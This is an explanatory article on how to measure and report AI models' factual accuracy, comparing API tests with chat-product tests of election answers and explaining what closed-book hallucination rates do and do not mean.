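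The sample was small, and the raters could see which model had written each answer. They also judged each answer as a whole, so one wrong detail could get a long reply marked inaccurate. When asked about wearing a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, Claude began "I do not have a definitive answer", and the raters marked the reply inaccurate. A grader who sorted answers into right, wrong and declined might have counted it as declined.

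### Was it a test of chatbots?

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, while the public would use the Meta AI chatbot. He said Meta had put the same questions to Meta AI, and most answers directed people to official sources. Google objected that the test had used the Gemini API through another company's service instead of the Gemini app. Anthropic was preparing a pop-up that would send Claude users to a voting website, but it would not appear in the API.

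The companies were right that the test didn't measure their chat products. AlgorithmWatch, which has run its own tests of election answers, also warns that API access alone doesn't allow fully realistic investigations.

Still, the API results aren't "meaningless." Angwin and colleagues replied that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may get the same kind of answers without knowing which model produced them. Llama 2, for example, was already available through chatbots from Perplexity Labs and Poe. The original report also acknowledged that the companies' own chatbots might do better or worse.

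Some of the news coverage was less careful. Burke (2024) begins an Associated Press story, *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’*, by saying that "popular chatbots are generating false and misleading information". Burke lists "ChatGPT-4" among the systems tested, although the test used GPT-4, not ChatGPT, and explains the use of APIs only further down.

### Six questions for the chat products

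In March 2024, Proof News asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Gemini six questions. Its article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI answered every voting question with a link to a government website, while Gemini kept suggesting a Google search. These stock replies weren't very informative, but they weren't wrong, so this small sample supported Meta's and Google's claims about their products.

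Some answers from ChatGPT and Claude were better than those from the API models. Both products' answers now included Texas's ban on campaign clothing near polling places. Claude's answer correctly included Nevada's election-day registration but linked to a website that doesn't exist, while ChatGPT's left out same-day registration. Neither product sent voters to the websites its maker had promised to recommend, and Anthropic blamed bugs for the delay.

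Much more than the access route changed between the chatbot and API results, so the gap alone does not show that the same models are more accurate in a chat product.

| | January 2024 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **Access route** | API | Free chat product |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| **Meta** | Llama 2 | Meta AI |
| **Google** | Gemini Pro preview, December 2023 | Gemini app, updated February 2024 |
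| **Questions** | 26 | 6 that had produced inaccurate answers |

Claude 3 Sonnet was newer than Claude 2 and may have contained more information about election law. GPT-3.5 was older and generally weaker than GPT-4, so a better model probably doesn't explain ChatGPT's improvement. Hidden instructions, a new safeguard or chance could all have contributed. The companies had also seen the six questions a month earlier.

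Browsing is a poor explanation for the better answers. The free version of ChatGPT couldn't browse the web at the time, and Anthropic didn't add web search to Claude until 2025. Meta AI and Gemini avoided errors by sending people elsewhere, which doesn't require a search.

The choice of questions also favoured the chat products. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. If it got the question wrong in January, it has a 50% chance of getting it right in March, even if nothing has changed. Retesting only the failures will therefore usually show an improvement. Proof News could have checked for this by resending the six questions to the APIs and including some questions that the API models had answered correctly.

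Even the January result is unclear for one of the six questions. Angwin and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 had recommended the county clerk's website for zip code 19121, and that its zip code answers were consistently accurate. Proof News later wrote that GPT-4 had sent voters to vote.org, and that the experts had rated this answer inaccurate. ChatGPT's better answer in March is an improvement only if the later account is right.

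The retest still serves its purpose of checking whether the companies were keeping their promises about election information, but we can't use it to determine how much the chat products changed accuracy or whether search would have helped.

### Election audits in 2026

By 2026, auditors were testing systems that could search, but not always through the chat products. In June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers about voting in ten US states. Its report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), describes the systems as "default consumer models", but the researchers reached five of the six through an API with web search enabled and used a chat product only for Meta AI.

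They explain this in their methods, warn that the API may lack a product's instructions and election safeguards, and say that Meta's results aren't directly comparable with the others. Meta's model had the lowest score on ordinary voter questions in English, with 61% of its answers accurate and complete, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. A reader who saw only those scores wouldn't know that the two models were tested through different access routes.

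For the five API models, ISD recorded whether each answer involved a web search. This is better than assuming a model searched because it could. However, the published analysis groups answers by whether they had citations, not by whether the model had searched. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably skipped the search in those cases.

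This fits the evidence that models make more errors when they don't search, but it doesn't show how much difference a search would have made, because models may skip the search on particular kinds of question. The grading rules also required some answers to direct voters to an official source, so an answer with no links could lose marks for that reason alone.

*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US non-profit States United, tested two products that the public uses: the free version of ChatGPT, without logging in, and Google's AI Overview, which appears above ordinary search results. In autumn 2025, it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In early 2026, it found none.

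The products may well have improved, but the two rounds tested them differently. The first used three types of question in six states, while the second used a wider range of questions in three states. Google also changed its output during the second round, often replacing the written summary with a list of links, as it did in at least 79 of the round's 402 answers. A list of links contains almost no factual claims, so the researchers had little to mark wrong.

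An answer can also be free of errors but leave out what the voter needs, so, as States United makes clear, an error rate of 0% doesn't mean the answers were complete. In the second round, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governor's races.

The group counted 3,481 links in the second round, and ChatGPT averaged about ten per answer, so the products were probably searching often. But in its methods, the group describes no log of searches and names the products but not the models behind them. The results are useful for describing what voters saw, but not for separating the effect of search from that of the model.

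The two audits used different models, dates, states and questions, so their results don't by themselves show that chat products make fewer errors than APIs. In ISD's test, 12% of the English answers to ordinary questions were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 0% in the second States United round. But ISD deliberately chose states with recent or disputed changes to voting rules, where errors were more likely.

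The definition of a failure can make an even bigger difference. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Reporting the 90% as an error rate would overstate factual errors by a factor of about 2.5.

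### A closed-book rate is not a product's error rate

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience at maximum effort. This does not mean that 59% of its answers are false, or that ChatGPT gets most facts wrong.

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, so the models couldn't search. Jackson and colleagues made the questions hard enough that only an expert in the subject should know the answers. A person using ChatGPT may ask easier questions, and the product can search for facts the model doesn't know.

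The rate's denominator also leaves out every question that Astra answered correctly. To find the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, the rate has to be combined with its accuracy:

wrong answers ÷ all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

If Astra's accuracy were 60%, for example, it would have answered about 24% of all the questions wrongly:

0.59 × 0.40 ≈ 0.24

The table applies the formula to published results for older models. The last column gives the share of answers that were wrong, leaving out partly correct and declined ones. The GPT-5.5 figures come from The Decoder, a news site that reproduced Artificial Analysis' charts, and the others come from Jackson and colleagues.

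| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate of the four but the lowest share of wrong answers in the last column. Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate because it often declined to answer. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5.

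The hallucination rate matters to someone who needs a model to admit when it doesn't know a fact, but the last column is more useful for judging how far to trust an answer they already have.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 wrongly and declines 25, which gives it a hallucination rate of 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to the 25 questions it declined, it will get 75 right and 25 wrong. Its hallucination rate will rise to 100%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers as before.

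Closed-book results are still worth publishing because they matter even for models that can search. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that expands the acronym as "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" will search for the wrong thing.

Other companies use "hallucination rate" for different measures. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed this to 2% within hours. OpenAI also lowered the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the corrections were meant to give the best estimate of the performance available to users.

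If one version of Astra has a rate of 2% and a later one has a rate of 59%, the gap is far more likely to come from different tests and definitions than from the model becoming 30 times worse. Anyone quoting such a figure should name the test, explain the rate in words, and give the date they read the page, in case the company revises it.

### How system cards label their results

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI put "Browsing Enabled" in the title of the chart that shows results with browsing, so readers can see the condition even if someone copies the chart without the surrounding text. But readers can't tell from the title how often the model actually browsed.

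Another chart in the card, "Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)", shows two error rates for each model and the average number of correct claims per answer.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

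The error rate of o3 was 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking when counted by claims and 4.6 times when counted by answers. OpenAI was right to publish both rates, because the two ratios give different impressions of how much the newer model improved. gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3 (last column), so it didn't reduce its errors just by saying less.

The title could still mislead a reader interested in access routes. "ChatGPT Production Traffic" describes where the conversations came from but doesn't make clear whether the models answered inside the full chat product, with its system prompt and other layers.

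Google's FACTS suite gives separate scores for closed-book questions and for questions with a search tool. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for journalists, also explains the two tests separately. Reporting both results is good practice, since a single factuality score would hide whether a model did well because it remembered the facts or because it looked them up.

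### What a fair report should state

Anyone reporting a gap between a chatbot and an API should give these details for both:

- The exact model identifier, or the product, plan and menu option if the company doesn't disclose the model, with the dates of the test.
- Whether search was off, optional or forced, which search tool the model used, and how often it searched. If the evaluator doesn't know, the report should say so.
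- Any other known differences, such as system prompts, safeguards, location or personal data.
- The number of questions and runs, and how the evaluator chose the questions. Readers especially need to know if the evaluator picked them because one system had already failed.
- The numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, with a definition of "wrong" and a clear denominator for every percentage.
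- Who or what graded the answers, and whether human graders knew which system had written them.

The evaluator should also report which of the four combinations of access route and search they didn't test. The herbarium experiment, for example, didn't include the API with search or ChatGPT without it, so a report should not present search as the proven cause of ChatGPT's lead.

A headline has no room for all of this, but it can use "AI models" instead of "chatbots" when the test used APIs, and add "without web search" when search was off. The first few sentences of the article can explain the denominator and name the systems.

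### Two sentences rewritten

The Associated Press story's statement that "popular chatbots are generating false and misleading information" could become:

In January 2024, experts tested five AI models through APIs and judged 51% of 130 answers about voting to be inaccurate. They did not test the companies' own chatbots, which may answer differently.

This version is longer, but it keeps the newsworthy finding and no longer suggests that the experts had tested ChatGPT. A more detailed version would add that GPT-4's rate was 19%, because the average doesn't show the large difference between the models.

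The other sentence is one that a reader might easily write after seeing the AA-Omniscience results: "GPT-6.2 Astra hallucinates 59% of the time." An accurate version would be:

> GPT-6.2 Astra was tested on difficult factual questions at maximum effort, without web search. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and either declined the rest or got them partly right.

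The article should also give Astra's accuracy on the test, so readers can work out what share of all the questions it got wrong. To report how often ChatGPT makes factual errors, a journalist would need results from ChatGPT itself, run with its default search settings on the kinds of questions people ask it.
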